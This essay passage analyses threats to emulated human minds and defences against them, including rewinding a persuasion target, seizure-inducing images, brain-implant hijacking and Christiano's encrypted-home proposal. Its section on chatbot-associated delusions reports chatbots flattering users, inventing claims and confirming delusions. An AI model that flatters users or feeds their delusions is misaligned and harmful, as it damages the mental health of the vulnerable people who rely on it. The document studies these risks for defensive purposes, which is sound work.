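Suppose 100 people each rate a proposal at 30 out of 100, and after a conversation their average rating is 35. Everyone may have moved to 35, in which case nobody supports the proposal. Or 90 people may have stayed at 30 while ten jumped to 80. The average is the same, since (90 × 30 + 10 × 80) / 100 = 35, but now ten people are firm supporters.

Persuading ten people in every hundred would be a very good result for a political campaign, but an attacker who needs one particular woman's signature would have only a one in ten chance of persuading her.

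For an emulated woman, it also matters why those ten people moved. Perhaps they are unusually easy to persuade, and the other 90 would refuse however often the attacker repeated the conversation. Or perhaps everyone has a 10 percent chance of giving in, depending on their mood and the exact wording. An experiment that tries each person once could give the same result in both cases. But if everyone has a 10 percent chance, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who can rewind his target will succeed at least once in n attempts with probability

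1 − 0.9^n

If each independent attempt at persuasion has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 65 percent after 10 attempts and 99 percent after 44. An attacker who needs only one signature can therefore get it reliably by repeating a method that usually fails.

The published results don't show which case is closer to the truth. In the 2026 experiments, 48 percent of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with various groups of humans. More than half of the opponents didn't switch, and some who did may have started close to the middle. In the competition with the two squares, some players chose the target almost every time and others showed little preference, so the average of 69.8 percent describes neither group well.

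Researchers can see how someone answers after a persuasive conversation, but not how the same person would have answered without it. Recruiting more people can't solve this problem alone, because comparing the two answers would require copying or rewinding the person.

### Are people hard to manipulate, or have the attackers been weak?

These experiments fit the view that people resist most attempts at manipulation and change their minds when they see evidence, which agrees with Mercier's conclusion that people are not strongly gullible. Chatbots persuaded people best by giving them information, and personal data hardly helped. One model made more false claims when the 2025 team told it to make facts up, but it was no more persuasive. Human persuaders of the same type also differed little in skill, typically by about 0.7 points, so none of them seems to have found a trick that works on everyone.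 A reasonable person arguably should move about 13 points out of 100 after hearing 37 relevant claims.

But responding to evidence protects people only if they can tell good evidence from bad, and the participants mostly couldn't. They could at least have looked things up later, whereas an emulated person's host could forge any source that person consulted.

The experiments may also understate the danger because the attackers were limited. The political conversations typically lasted about 10 to 15 minutes, and people could leave. Nobody could rewind the participants, copy them or try thousands of messages on them. Choosing the best of 12 replies is a very small search. Rare but severe reactions, such as the delusions that some people have reported after using chatbots, would also barely change an average.

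Researchers could test some of this disagreement now by measuring how much more persuasive a chatbot becomes as it chooses from more replies. If the persuasiveness of replies follows a bell curve, the best of 12 will typically be 1.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. A search that gains 2.3 points with 12 replies would then gain only about 5.5 points with 10,000. But a few replies might be far more persuasive than a bell curve predicts, and a large search could find them. The experiment is feasible because volunteers would need to read only the winning replies. However, if the model that scores the replies is poor, people could look more resistant than they are.

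It would also help to know why making more claims is more persuasive. In 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues suggested three explanations that their data couldn't separate. Each claim might add a little, a long list might suggest a strong case, or more claims might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. The last possibility is the most worrying for an emulated person, because an attacker could rewind the emulation and try different arguments until one worked, then use that argument alone. Researchers could present claims one at a time and ask for a new rating after each. Many small changes would suggest that people add up evidence, while a single large change would suggest that each person has one argument that convinces them.

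Researchers could make repeated attempts on the same volunteers, using a different issue each time, to see whether the same people always give in. If they do, most people may be fairly safe from an attacker who tries again. If different people give in each time, rewinding is more dangerous. Researchers could also give a chatbot years of a volunteer's messages instead of nine facts. If that still added less than a point, it would be good evidence that surrogate models built from old letters pose little threat.

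None of these experiments would directly test rewinding. If someone emulates a mouse, researchers could have the emulation play the game with the two squares, and compare an adversary trained on copies of the emulation with one trained on an imitation of it. If training on copies works much better, Dezfouli's 70 percent probably understates how far an attacker with a copy of a person could steer that person's simple choices.

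## Harm outside the laboratory: flashing images, chatbots and implants

Experimenters are not allowed to try to injure volunteers, and a study of a few hundred people would probably miss a reaction that affects one person in several thousand. Evidence of rare, severe harm therefore comes mostly from accidents, crimes and medical records. It is harder to interpret than experimental evidence because nobody controlled what the victims saw or checked their condition beforehand.

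### How a flashing picture causes a seizure

Photosensitive epilepsy is the clearest known case of visual input disrupting a brain. Jordan and Vanderheiden (2024), in *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy*, explain that to trigger a seizure, an image has to excite enough neurons in the visual cortex and make them fire rhythmically and together. Regular flashing and some bold, still patterns can do both. A large flashing area is more dangerous than a small one because it excites more of the cortex. Most brains have mechanisms that stop so many neurons from firing in sync, but these may be impaired in people with the condition.

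About one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy, according to an often-cited estimate. A review for the Epilepsy Foundation, *Photic- and pattern-induced seizures* (2005), gives that figure only for people aged 5 to 24, and puts the whole population at about one in 10,000. Somewhere between 0.3 and 8 percent of people show an abnormal brain response to flashing light, but not all of them have seizures. Doctors rarely test for this response, so some people first learn they are susceptible when they have a seizure. A faithful emulation of a susceptible person would presumably inherit the condition, and the emulated person might not know about it either.

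A few people are much more sensitive. Jordan and Vanderheiden cite reports of people who reacted to a single bright flash, and of one who could react to imagining flashes. No filter on the senses would protect that person if someone asked them to picture a strobe light.

### The Pokémon broadcast

On 16 December 1997, Japanese television showed an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* in which large areas of colour alternated rapidly, and 685 children went to hospital. It is doubtful that all 685 had epileptic seizures, although Salon's *Dangerous cartoons* (1999) reported that they did. An official report concluded that over 10 percent of viewers had symptoms, including headaches and dizziness.

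*Pokémon Contagion* (Radford and Bartholomew, 2001) argues that photosensitive epilepsy explains only a tiny fraction of the more than 12,000 reported cases of sick children. It attributes most of the rest to mass psychogenic illness, in which anxiety produces symptoms that spread from person to person. On this account, a few children had seizures and dramatic news reports then frightened the others. Some news programmes replayed the clip that evening, and more people then sought medical help, which either the flashing or the fear could explain.

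If Radford and Bartholomew are right, the flashing injured few people, and the news about it made thousands ill. An attacker might be able to cause the same panic with an invented news report and no flashing.

Furusho, Suzuki and colleagues (2002), in *A comparison survey of seizures and other symptoms of Pokemon phenomenon*, surveyed the families of children who visited 14 clinics for other reasons in the two months after the episode. Among 1,373 replies they found 67 affected children, ten of whom had had seizures. At a rate of one in 4,000, you would expect fewer than one. Families of affected children may have been more likely to reply, but the episode may also have exposed a susceptibility that earlier estimates had missed. Of the children with seizures, 80 percent had a personal or family history of seizures.

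HealthDay's *Epilepsy Predisposed Kids to Pokémon Seizures* reports on a later follow-up of the patients, which found that many of those who had more seizures had already been diagnosed with epilepsy before the broadcast. Others developed epilepsy afterwards, but probably would have done so without the cartoon. The broadcast seems to have triggered seizures that these children were already prone to.

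Researchers also examined the televisions of 13 photosensitive children and found that those who had seizures during the episode had sets that gave off more deep red light, whatever was on the screen. In an emulation, the sensory encoder would take the place of the television, so a message that is harmless under one encoder might be dangerous under another.

### Deliberate attacks and the law

In 2008, people posted flashing animations on forums run by the Epilepsy Foundation, an American charity. In December 2016, somebody sent a flashing image to Kurt Eichenwald, a journalist with epilepsy, along with the words "YOU DESERVE A SEIZURE FOR YOUR POSTS", as Threatpost reports. He opened it and had a seizure.

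A Texas grand jury indicted a man for assault and listed the tweet and the GIF as parts of a deadly weapon (Fortune, 2017). Federal prosecutors had also charged him with cyberstalking but dropped that case in November 2017 (Curriden, 2017).

Other attackers targeted many people at once. In the first week of November 2019, more than 30 Twitter accounts flooded the Epilepsy Foundation's handle and related hashtags with strobing videos. It was National Epilepsy Awareness Month, when the Foundation said the greatest number of people with epilepsy were likely to be following. New Atlas noted that nobody knew how many people the attack had affected. The attackers didn't need a model of anyone's brain because they could send the same videos to many people who shared a known weakness.

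In Britain, attackers targeted an online fundraiser by Zach, an eight-year-old boy with epilepsy. He was unharmed, but other people with the condition reported seizures, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The campaign that followed led to section 183 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, in force since 31 January 2024 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The section makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to send flashing images electronically with the intention of harming someone with epilepsy. Harm includes alarm or distress as well as a seizure, and the offence applies whether the image plays automatically or the victim has to press play.

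The Act does not treat an internet service as the sender of what its users post. But it separately criminalises showing someone such images on a device, which is closer to what a malicious host would do to an emulated person.

### Why limits on flashing work

Looking away does not reliably protect people from flashing images, because they take at least 160 milliseconds to react to something they see. By then, a video running at 60 frames per second has shown about nine frames. Regulators therefore limit what reaches the screen. Britain introduced guidelines after a 1993 advertisement for instant noodles caused seizures in at least three people. Jordan and Vanderheiden compare five major sets of guidelines that now cover broadcasts, other video and websites.

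The guidelines differ in detail but use similar measures. Most allow no more than three flashes in any one second. They generally disregard flashing that covers less than a quarter of the screen or changes brightness by no more than 20 candelas per square metre, a tenth of the assumed maximum for an ordinary screen. They also warn about deep red, which can be dangerous even when the brightness hardly changes.

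According to one model, among people who would react to the worst possible flicker on a 60-inch television, only 0.1 percent would still be at risk from programmes that followed Britain's 2001 limits. The true figure could be quite different, because the model treats flicker rate, brightness and area as independent risks, and experiments have mostly varied only one at a time. Complaints and cases did fall in Britain and Japan, where regulators enforced the rules.

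The filter works because researchers know which feature is dangerous, software can measure that feature, and hardly anyone needs to see it. A person once took 30 to 60 minutes to check one minute of suspicious video frame by frame, but programs now do this automatically. An editor can usually slow down a flash without spoiling the story, but a filter that deleted all frightening news from an emulated woman's letters would remove things she badly needs to know.

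A host could apply these limits to the signals that reach her simulated eyes. This would be safer than checking each file as it arrived, because the same file flashes more strongly on a brighter screen, and many phones are now several times as bright as the guidelines assume. Her surroundings would also be generated as she looked at them, as in a video game, so nobody could check them in advance. Apple added a simple live filter in 2023, a setting that dims flashing lights in content shown on its devices.

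Filters also miss sources of harm that nobody thought to regulate. *Red-light flashing pens and seizures in children* (Gasparini, Dainelli and colleagues, 2025) describes two girls, aged 9 and 10, who had seizures triggered by a flashing pen popular among children, a toy that rules for television don't cover.

### Delusions after long conversations

Since 2025, doctors have published a growing number of reports of people whose delusions appeared or worsened during heavy chatbot use. Some call this "AI psychosis". Nobody seems to have set out to harm these people, so the messages were not adversarial inputs. These cases are still relevant because the conversations could go on for months, far longer than those in the persuasion experiments.

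*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. A chatbot had appeared to confirm his delusions and had contradicted medical advice. But the diagnosis was mania caused by a substance, so the chatbot may have reinforced an illness that it didn't start.

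*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports a case in which the cause is even harder to identify. The parents of a 13-year-old girl found thousands of chatbot messages on her phone, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely assured her that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur and was hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. But she also had a fever, cold symptoms and fluctuating confusion, and hadn't slept for a week. Infection and lack of sleep can both disturb thinking.

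Heavy chatbot use could cause delusions, but the illness could also come first and lead someone to stop sleeping and talk to a chatbot all night. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose what they call a provisional mechanism that combines the two. A vulnerable person uses a chatbot intensively, and the chatbot feeds their delusions by flattering them and making things up. This seems plausible, but the case reports can't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

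Population figures can't show whether chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their messages, or about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users it claimed at the time. But the World Health Organization estimates that roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so a service this large would have many users with psychosis even if chatbots had no effect on anyone.

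Researchers could get better evidence by tracking first episodes of psychosis in hospitals. If chatbots often cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, first episodes should become more common as chatbot use spreads, especially in the age groups that use chatbots most. Researchers could also use saved conversations to check whether a delusion first appeared in the user's messages or in the chatbot's replies. If delusions usually start with the user, the main danger to an emulated person might be a companion who agrees with everything she says, which an attacker could easily supply.

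### Implants that write to the brain

Flashing images and conversations reach the brain through the senses, whereas deep brain stimulation acts on it directly. Surgeons place electrodes inside the brain, usually to treat Parkinson's disease, and connect them to a pulse generator under the skin. Clinicians adjust the settings by radio. Deep brain stimulation is the nearest real counterpart to a direct write to an emulated brain, though it alters the activity of many neurons at once and cannot edit a chosen memory.

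Even so, an implant can change a person's feelings faster than any argument or picture did in the earlier experiments. In 1999 Bejjani and colleagues described a woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression who fell into despair within seconds when her doctors switched on one electrode contact. Her mood recovered within about 90 seconds after they switched it off. The doctors had been looking for the contact that best relieved her movement symptoms, and the one that caused the despair was at a slightly different position in her brain.

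Denning, Matsuoka and Kohno argued in 2009 that designers of neural devices should plan for deliberate attacks as well as malfunctions. In 2016 Pycroft and colleagues called the hijacking of a brain implant "brainjacking". *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* (2018) explains that they distinguished blind attacks from targeted ones. In a blind attack, the attacker knows little about the patient and switches off the treatment or tries to damage tissue by overstimulating it. A targeted attack uses knowledge of the patient and implant, and Pycroft and colleagues thought it might cause pain or alter emotions and impulse control.

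These worries have some technical basis. In 2018 Marin and colleagues worked out how a widely used commercial neurostimulator communicated with the device that programs it. They found that the radio messages were neither encrypted nor authenticated, so the implant could not check who was sending it commands. They demonstrated attacks in a laboratory, not on a patient.

Newer implants that respond to brain activity can fail in other ways too. *Advancing Brain-Computer Interface Closed-Loop Systems for Neurorehabilitation* (2025) warns that malicious input could corrupt the machine learning inside such a device, so that it fails to warn of a seizure. An internal monitor guarding an emulated mind could have the same problem. *Cybersecurity of brain–computer interfaces* (2022) also discusses doctored software updates, but suggests that steering someone's thoughts towards particular actions may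 only become possible in the distant future.

The recommended safeguards are mostly ordinary computer security measures. In 2025 Schroder and colleagues called for strong authentication of any change to an implant's software, encryption of data going to and from the brain, updates that don't require surgery, and as little network connection as possible. But in an emergency, a doctor may need to get into an implant quickly without the patient's usual password. Marin and colleagues proposed generating a secret key from the patient's own brain signals and passing it to a programmer that touches the patient's skin, so that an attacker across the room could not obtain it.

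In 2018 the brainjacking paper described an attack on a deep brain stimulator as still hypothetical, as far as was known, and nobody appears to have publicly confirmed one on a patient since. This is limited reassurance, because few people have these implants, an attacker would gain little from targeting most of them, and a subtle attack might pass for a worsening of the patient's disease.

Engineers can protect an implant without understanding the brain, because commands have to arrive over a radio link that the engineers designed. But the clinician still has access to the implant, as a host would to an emulated mind, and the host's changes would not wear off when the equipment was switched off.

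### Weaknesses nobody has found yet

A single well-documented case can prove that an attack is possible. Eichenwald's seizure shows that a picture on a screen can physically injure someone, but it doesn't show how many other harmful pictures there are.

Suppose a million people watch a film and none of them has a seizure. If each viewer's risk were p, the chance of seeing no seizures would be (1 − p)^1,000,000, which falls below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3 in a million. The risk to similar viewers is therefore probably below about 3 in a million. But this calculation applies only to that film, and an attacker would look for a different one.

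Everyday experience has the same limitation on a larger scale. People move their eyes about three times a second, so an 80-year-old has had around 5 billion glimpses of the world. Those glimpses are good evidence that ordinary scenes rarely do harm, but almost none of them came from a search for harmful scenes.

We also notice some kinds of harm more easily than others. A child having a seizure in front of the television gets taken to hospital, and 685 children arriving on one evening make the news. If a picture made people slightly more trusting for an hour, nobody would report it to a doctor.

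Even experts on a known weakness can miss part of it. Britain already had limits on flashing before the *Pokémon* broadcast, written by people who knew the research on photosensitive epilepsy. Guidelines began to list red flashes as a separate danger only after the cartoon had accidentally put hundreds of children in hospital.

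## Encrypting an emulated mind together with its environment

A host that can dim flashing lights to protect an emulated woman could also brighten them to hurt her. In *Secure homes for digital people* (October 2021), Paul Christiano proposed removing that power by encrypting a mind and its private surroundings as a single program that strangers could run but not read or edit. He presented the idea as a fun cryptography problem and possible material for science fiction, not as an engineering plan.

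### What the occupant would control

The emulated woman would live in a comfortable virtual home and decide every detail of it. Messages would reach the home's software before they reached her. She could choose whether to hear a caller, and whether he appeared as a voice, text or a visible figure. She could also visit a virtual world run by somebody else. That world's server would determine what she saw and heard, but only within limits she had set, and she could quickly retreat to her home.

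Nobody else could directly alter the emulated person's simulated body or mental state, and she would have as much control over both as feasible. She could pause herself for as long as she liked, or permanently. She would have private storage that nobody could tamper with, and computers on which she could check signatures or hold encrypted conversations.

Christiano thinks the home could use terabytes of memory and trillions of operations per second without adding much to the computing resources needed to run the person in it. Most of the extra computing resources would go to the encryption.

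### The controller

Christiano treats the woman and her home as a program that runs in steps:

(S[t+1], output[t]) = C(S[t], input[t])

Here S[t] is the complete state of the woman and her home at step t, and C is the software that computes what happens next. The input is whatever arrives from outside during that step, and the output is whatever she sends out.

Encrypting the state is not enough, because a host needs the key to run C, and with the key it could read everything. People usually avoid this problem by keeping the key on a device of their own, but an emulated woman may not have one. Christiano therefore puts the key, called sk, inside the program and obfuscates the program, which means rewriting it so that others can run it but cannot learn or alter its inner workings. He calls the result the controller. The host gives it the encrypted state and an input, and the controller does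 the following:

1. It checks that the encrypted state has a valid signature made with sk, and refuses to continue if it doesn't.
2. It decrypts the state.
3. It runs C for one step.
4. It encrypts and signs the new state.
5. It gives the host the new encrypted state and the output.

Suppose the woman's sister writes to ask whether she is free on Sunday. The host passes the letter to the controller along with the latest encrypted state. Inside the controller, the home's software follows the woman's settings and puts the letter in an envelope on the doormat. The host gets back a block of data it can't read and an empty output. Many steps later, the woman opens the envelope and writes a reply, which appears in the output for the host to forward. The host can read both letters unless the sisters encrypt them, but it can't see whether the woman hesitated before answering.

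Suppose the host wants to make her more trusting. If it changes a single bit of the stored state, the signature no longer matches and the controller won't run. The host can't make a new signature without sk. It also doesn't know which part of the data encodes what, and the altered data would decrypt to noise. Combining half of Tuesday's state with half of Friday's fails too, because each signature covers one complete state.

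But an unaltered old state still has a valid signature, so the host can rewind the woman or run several copies of her. The host can also stop running her. The second half of Christiano's proposal uses signed time steps and trusted hardware to deal with copying and rewinding.

### What obfuscation promises

Ideally, an obfuscated program would be a black box that reveals nothing except its outputs. Cryptographers have proved that this is impossible for programs in general, so they aim for a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. For example, one program might compute a² − b² and the other (a + b)(a − b).

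*Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes a simple method that is far too slow to use. You list every program of the same size that does the same job, and publish whichever comes first in alphabetical order. Both programs above would give the same published program, so nobody can tell from it which one you started with.

This doesn't guarantee that the controller's key stays secret. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), an efficient scheme of this kind is equivalent to the best possible obfuscation, so it hides as much as any other method could. But if every possible version of the controller gave away its key, this one would too. Someone would have to prove that at least one version keeps the key secret. Christiano leaves the analysis as "an easy exercise", but acknowledges that such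 confidence is often misplaced, especially in cryptography.

The setup is another weak point. Someone has to start with an unprotected copy of the woman, obfuscate it together with the home, and then destroy the unprotected copy. The clinic that scanned her brain would have had an unprotected copy too, and if one employee kept it, a thief could steal that copy without breaking any encryption.

### What it would cost

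Christiano thinks obfuscating everything would slow the computation by a factor closer to 10 billion than to 10, and he doubts that research will reduce the slowdown enough to obfuscate a whole person. He suggests obfuscating only a small controller and having the host simulate the brain under a kind of protection that needs less computation.

One candidate is homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it. Dragonsphere Report's *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* (2021) repeats a simple example. If you encrypt 4 and 5, add the encrypted numbers and decrypt the result, you get 9. A host could simulate the woman's neurons in this way without seeing their activity. Computing on encrypted data is slower, and Christiano guesses that the slowdown would eventually settle at a factor of 100 to 1,000.

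Homomorphic encryption alone would not stop the host from editing the woman's mind. Someone who can add two encrypted numbers can also add 1 to an encrypted 9 without knowing that it is a 9. If the layout of the emulation software is public, a host might strengthen chosen synapses or raise the level of a simulated drug in this way, without being able to read any of the encrypted data. The host must therefore supply a proof that it followed the emulation's rules exactly. The controller would check this proof, which is much quicker than repeating the calculation, and decrypt her outgoing messages only if it is valid.

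Christiano could imagine the computational overhead of these proofs getting closer to a factor of 2 than to a factor of 100. A proof shows that the host ran the computation correctly but doesn't keep the woman's state secret, so she would still need some form of encryption. He hopes that this could also come to require little extra computation, because it only has to hide the state of the brain, not the fact that the host is simulating one. He would not be surprised if the total overhead came down to a factor of 2, but he also finds 10 or 10,000 quite plausible.

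Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimate for a human brain simulated as a network of spiking neurons was about 10^18 operations per second, roughly what one of today's fastest scientific supercomputers can do. Christiano's guesses then give these figures:

| Protection | Slowdown | Operations per second to run at human speed | Time to live one day on a computer with 10^18 operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
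| None | 1 | 10^18 | 1 day |
| Verified outside computation, if it gets very cheap | 2 | 2 × 10^18 | 2 days |
| Homomorphic encryption | 100 to 1,000 | 10^20 to 10^21 | 100 days to 2.7 years |
| Full obfuscation | 10^10 | 10^28 | 27 million years |

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a more detailed electrical model would need 10^22 operations per second, which would multiply every figure in the third column by 10,000.

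A 1,000-fold slowdown would ruin her social life with anyone outside. A friend who said hello would wait about 17 minutes for each second she took to respond. But an attacker who had only her encrypted copy would face the same slowdown. The search through 10^8 queries would take as much computation as running one person without encryption for 95,000 years, rather than 95.

Christiano expects that some emulated people will eventually be able to afford this protection, but that it will probably stay too expensive for most. He hopes most will feel secure for other reasons.

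### The state of the cryptography

In 2020 the cryptographers Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build indistinguishability obfuscation from well-founded assumptions. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, calls this an amazing theoretical result but "not even remotely close to being practical", and says that simple calculations take several days.

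Machina iO, a small team at the Ethereum Foundation, is trying to make obfuscation usable. Its plan resembles Christiano's. In *MachinaIO*, Sora and Enrico propose doing the main computation under homomorphic encryption and obfuscating only the parts that check the proof and decrypt the result. They cite a 2013 paper for this design, so the idea behind Christiano's controller is an established one.

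The programs they can obfuscate are still tiny. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter based on an interview with the team, reports that obfuscating a circuit with a 4-bit input can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. Such a circuit has only 16 possible inputs, so a 16-row table could list everything it does. Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, adds that the implementation hid only a key, not the whole circuit, that the team could not prove one of its components secure, and that its security settings might be too optimistic.

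The controller would have to handle far larger inputs. According to Sora and Enrico, suitable proofs take up more than 10 kilobytes, or about 80,000 bits. PSE's roadmap for 2026, *Machina iO*, set a target of inputs of at least 64 bits for the third quarter and scheduled work on proof checking to start in the fourth. PSE listed the roadmap as 10 percent complete.

Longer inputs also make it harder to guarantee security. To match the security proof, some of the scheme's parameters must grow roughly as 2^L, where L is the number of input bits, which is infeasible for 80,000 bits. Sora and Enrico plan to use smaller parameters for now, and point out that there isn't necessarily a known attack on them. This is reasonable for a prototype but less so for a person who might need protection for centuries. In *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO*, Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) obfuscate certain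 long-running programs under a weaker assumption, so theorists may eventually reduce this problem.

In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) estimate that they made one stage of obfuscation at least 2^118 (about 3 × 10^35) times faster. They still describe obfuscation as far from practical, because another stage now takes almost all the time. If one stage could be sped up that much, Christiano's factor of 10 billion was probably too low for earlier schemes of this type.

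Nobody has shown that obfuscation has to be as inefficient as it is in existing schemes. *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Lu, Mazor and colleagues, 2026) proves, under a standard assumption, that an efficient scheme must add at least on the order of s/log s logic gates to a circuit of s gates. For a billion gates this is a few percent, ignoring constant factors. Existing schemes add far more. The result is about the circuit's size, not its speed.

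Homomorphic encryption is much more developed. In *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, Mihara (2026) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits while everything stayed encrypted. Ten passes over 4,800 images took about 50 minutes on a graphics processor. The network correctly identified 90.35 percent of test images, compared with 90.41 percent for an otherwise identical unencrypted network. In a shorter test, the graphics processor was almost 49 times as fast as Mihara's program on an ordinary processor.

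This is encouraging because an emulated person also has to keep learning, and the training required no help from anyone with the key. But a brain is far more complex than a network trained on digits. Homomorphic encryption is best suited to addition and multiplication, whereas a neuron fires only if its input passes a threshold, and such comparisons are awkward to compute on encrypted numbers. Mihara also compares two kinds of processor rather than encrypted and unencrypted training, so these results cannot confirm Christiano's guess of 100 to 1,000.

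The encryption would also have to last, because a thief could keep a stolen copy of the emulation until someone broke the encryption. Re-encrypting the original with a better scheme wouldn't protect that copy. According to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), the main open question in the field is whether any obfuscation can withstand quantum computers. The current candidates based on lattice problems, which seem hard even for quantum computers, all rely on new assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken.

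### What encryption leaves open

Even perfect encryption protects only what is inside the home, and the woman has to send and receive letters. The NSO attack worked because a phone automatically opened a malicious picture, and the home's software would also have to open whatever arrives. That software runs inside the controller, where the woman's state is not encrypted. If an attacker used a malformed picture to take control of the software, they could make it send out her code as an ordinary message, which the controller would deliver.

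Christiano thinks that with today's software engineering this would be fatal unless the home were extremely simple. A home that accepted only plain text, for example, would have no image decoder to attack. He expects that in the long run, writing a secure home will be easier than making the cryptography fast enough. Repairs could still be a problem. If outsiders could install updates, an attacker could send a false one, and if they couldn't, the woman would have to judge for herself whether an update was genuine.

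An attacker could also persuade her to reveal her own code. Christiano suggests that she might give up the ability to inspect it, or restrict herself in other ways, but he suspects that enough persuasion would still get her into trouble. Without access to the code, she could not give it away in a moment of panic, but she could still reveal a password or sign a contract.

Her ordinary messages would also still help an attacker build a surrogate model of her. If he started with a system that already imitates people well, he might need very few of her letters. The home could rephrase her letters to remove her personal style, but then her friends might not recognise her. She could instead write only to people she trusts not to keep her letters, but that would make it hard to form new friendships.

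The host could still pause her without her noticing. It could also threaten to delete her unless she cooperated, and she would be unable to tell whether it was bluffing.

### Alone in the home

Readers of Christiano's proposal objected that a woman who retreats into her home to escape an attacker has put herself in solitary confinement. She has a pleasant house and perhaps a garden, but the attacker controls her only connection to the outside world.

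Christiano replied that living in a secure home need not be lonely in ordinary times. Two people could stay in their own homes and have a call that feels like talking in the same room, or even touching. Each home would decide how to show the other person. The two people could also prove their identities with secret keys kept inside their homes, so that a host who controlled the connection could not listen in or impersonate either of them.

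He conceded that a captor could cut her off from her friends. She could then ignore the captor and do other things at home, or pause herself. One reader suggested that she could create companions, perhaps modified copies of herself. She might find them a poor substitute for her sister, and any copies would be trapped in the same house.

A friend who moved in would have to trust her completely or bring a separate secure home. Running one encrypted home inside another multiplies the slowdowns, so if each home ran 100 times slower, the friend would run 10,000 times slower. A prisoner would also have to get the friend's file from her captor, who could supply a fake.

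A better defence of the proposal is that a captor would have little reason to run her. A company that planned to profit from stolen workers would gain nothing if they paused themselves whenever it mistreated them. The proposal therefore protects her from someone who wants to use her, but not from someone content to delete her. People will disagree about whether deletion is better than captivity, but the home would at least let her choose for herself.

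Christiano would prefer the simpler approach of having emulated people keep physical control of the computers they run on. But he expects most of them to live close together in efficiently packed "cities" so that they can talk without long delays, and there they would probably depend on infrastructure that someone else controls. He thinks they would generally rely on trust in that situation rather than elaborate cryptography.

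### A chip that nobody can write to

Another reader suggested replacing the cryptography with a special chip. A technician would load the woman's personality into the chip's memory and then blow a fuse, permanently cutting off outside write access to that memory. She could still learn and change, but only through the chip's own rules for updating her synapses.

The chip would avoid the slowdown, since it would run her unencrypted. It would also stop the host from editing her memories or loyalties, if the hardware worked as intended. But *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* points out that attackers have broken many kinds of secure hardware, and calls for methods that use a small amount of secure hardware to protect a large computation. The chip instead requires all of the hardware that runs her brain to be secure. At 10^18 operations per second, that hardware would currently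 fill a large room.

The fuse would also keep out people who wanted to help. Doctors sometimes need emergency access to a brain implant, and an emulated woman might need someone to correct a fault in her memory that she could not repair from inside.

Outsiders who couldn't write to the chip could still read the emulated person's memory, copy her onto an ordinary computer and edit her there. The designers could allow reading only with her consent, so that she could still move to another chip. But before agreeing, she would need to know that the new machine really was a protected chip, and she might have to rely on the host's claim that it was.

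## Preventing unauthorized copying and rewinding

Christiano's encrypted home stops a host from reading or editing an emulated woman, but not from copying her or restarting her from an old encrypted state. The obfuscated controller can't detect that the state is old, because it stores nothing between steps and gets all its input from the host. A clock wouldn't help, since the host would supply the time too.

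An ordinary computer stores everything as bits that anyone can copy, and a program that starts from the same bits can always run again with a different input. Better encryption would not fix this, and *Secure homes for digital people* acknowledges that classical computers alone cannot prevent copying or rewinding. Christiano's three remedies therefore all rely on something outside the program that the host cannot copy.

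### A counter that only rises

The simplest remedy is a small tamper-resistant chip with a secret signing key and a counter. When the host gives the chip an input, the chip signs it together with the current count, then adds one to the count. The controller tracks which step the woman has reached and does not advance her without a signature for that step.

Suppose the emulated woman has reached step 5,001, and the host sends her a letter asking for her password. The chip signs the letter for step 5,001, and she refuses to answer. The host then restores her from a copy saved before the letter arrived and tries to send a friendlier version. But the chip will now sign only for step 5,002, and the restored woman is waiting for step 5,001, so the host can only give her the original letter again.

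A host can replay a letter to an emulated person repeatedly, but it learns nothing new as long as nothing else about the run can vary. Any random noise in her neurons would have to be generated from a secret inside her encrypted state, because a host that chose the noise might get a different answer to the same letter.

If an emulated person wants a second copy of herself, she can authorise one by giving it the public key of another chip. The manufacturer should have signed that key, because otherwise the host could fake a chip in software and use it to sign anything. A trusted person elsewhere could do the chip's job instead, but every new input would then have to wait for a round trip to that person's computer.

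Engineers already use rising counters against rollback attacks, in which an attacker gives a program old data that it cannot recognise as old. Much of this work concerns trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that even the computer's owner should not be able to read. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that allows ten guesses at a password and stores the count on disk. An attacker can crash the program, restore an earlier copy of the disk and start guessing again. When the program restarts, it cannot tell this attack from an ordinary crash.

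Real counters have been slow. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reports that the ones available with Intel's SGX, an early trusted execution environment, could increase at most 20 times per second and wore out with use. That would be fast enough to deliver letters to someone running at human speed, but if she ran 1,000 times as fast, she could receive a new input only once every 50 seconds of her own time. According to Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025), most of the newest trusted execution environments have no counter, so designers have to add a separate chip or use an online service.

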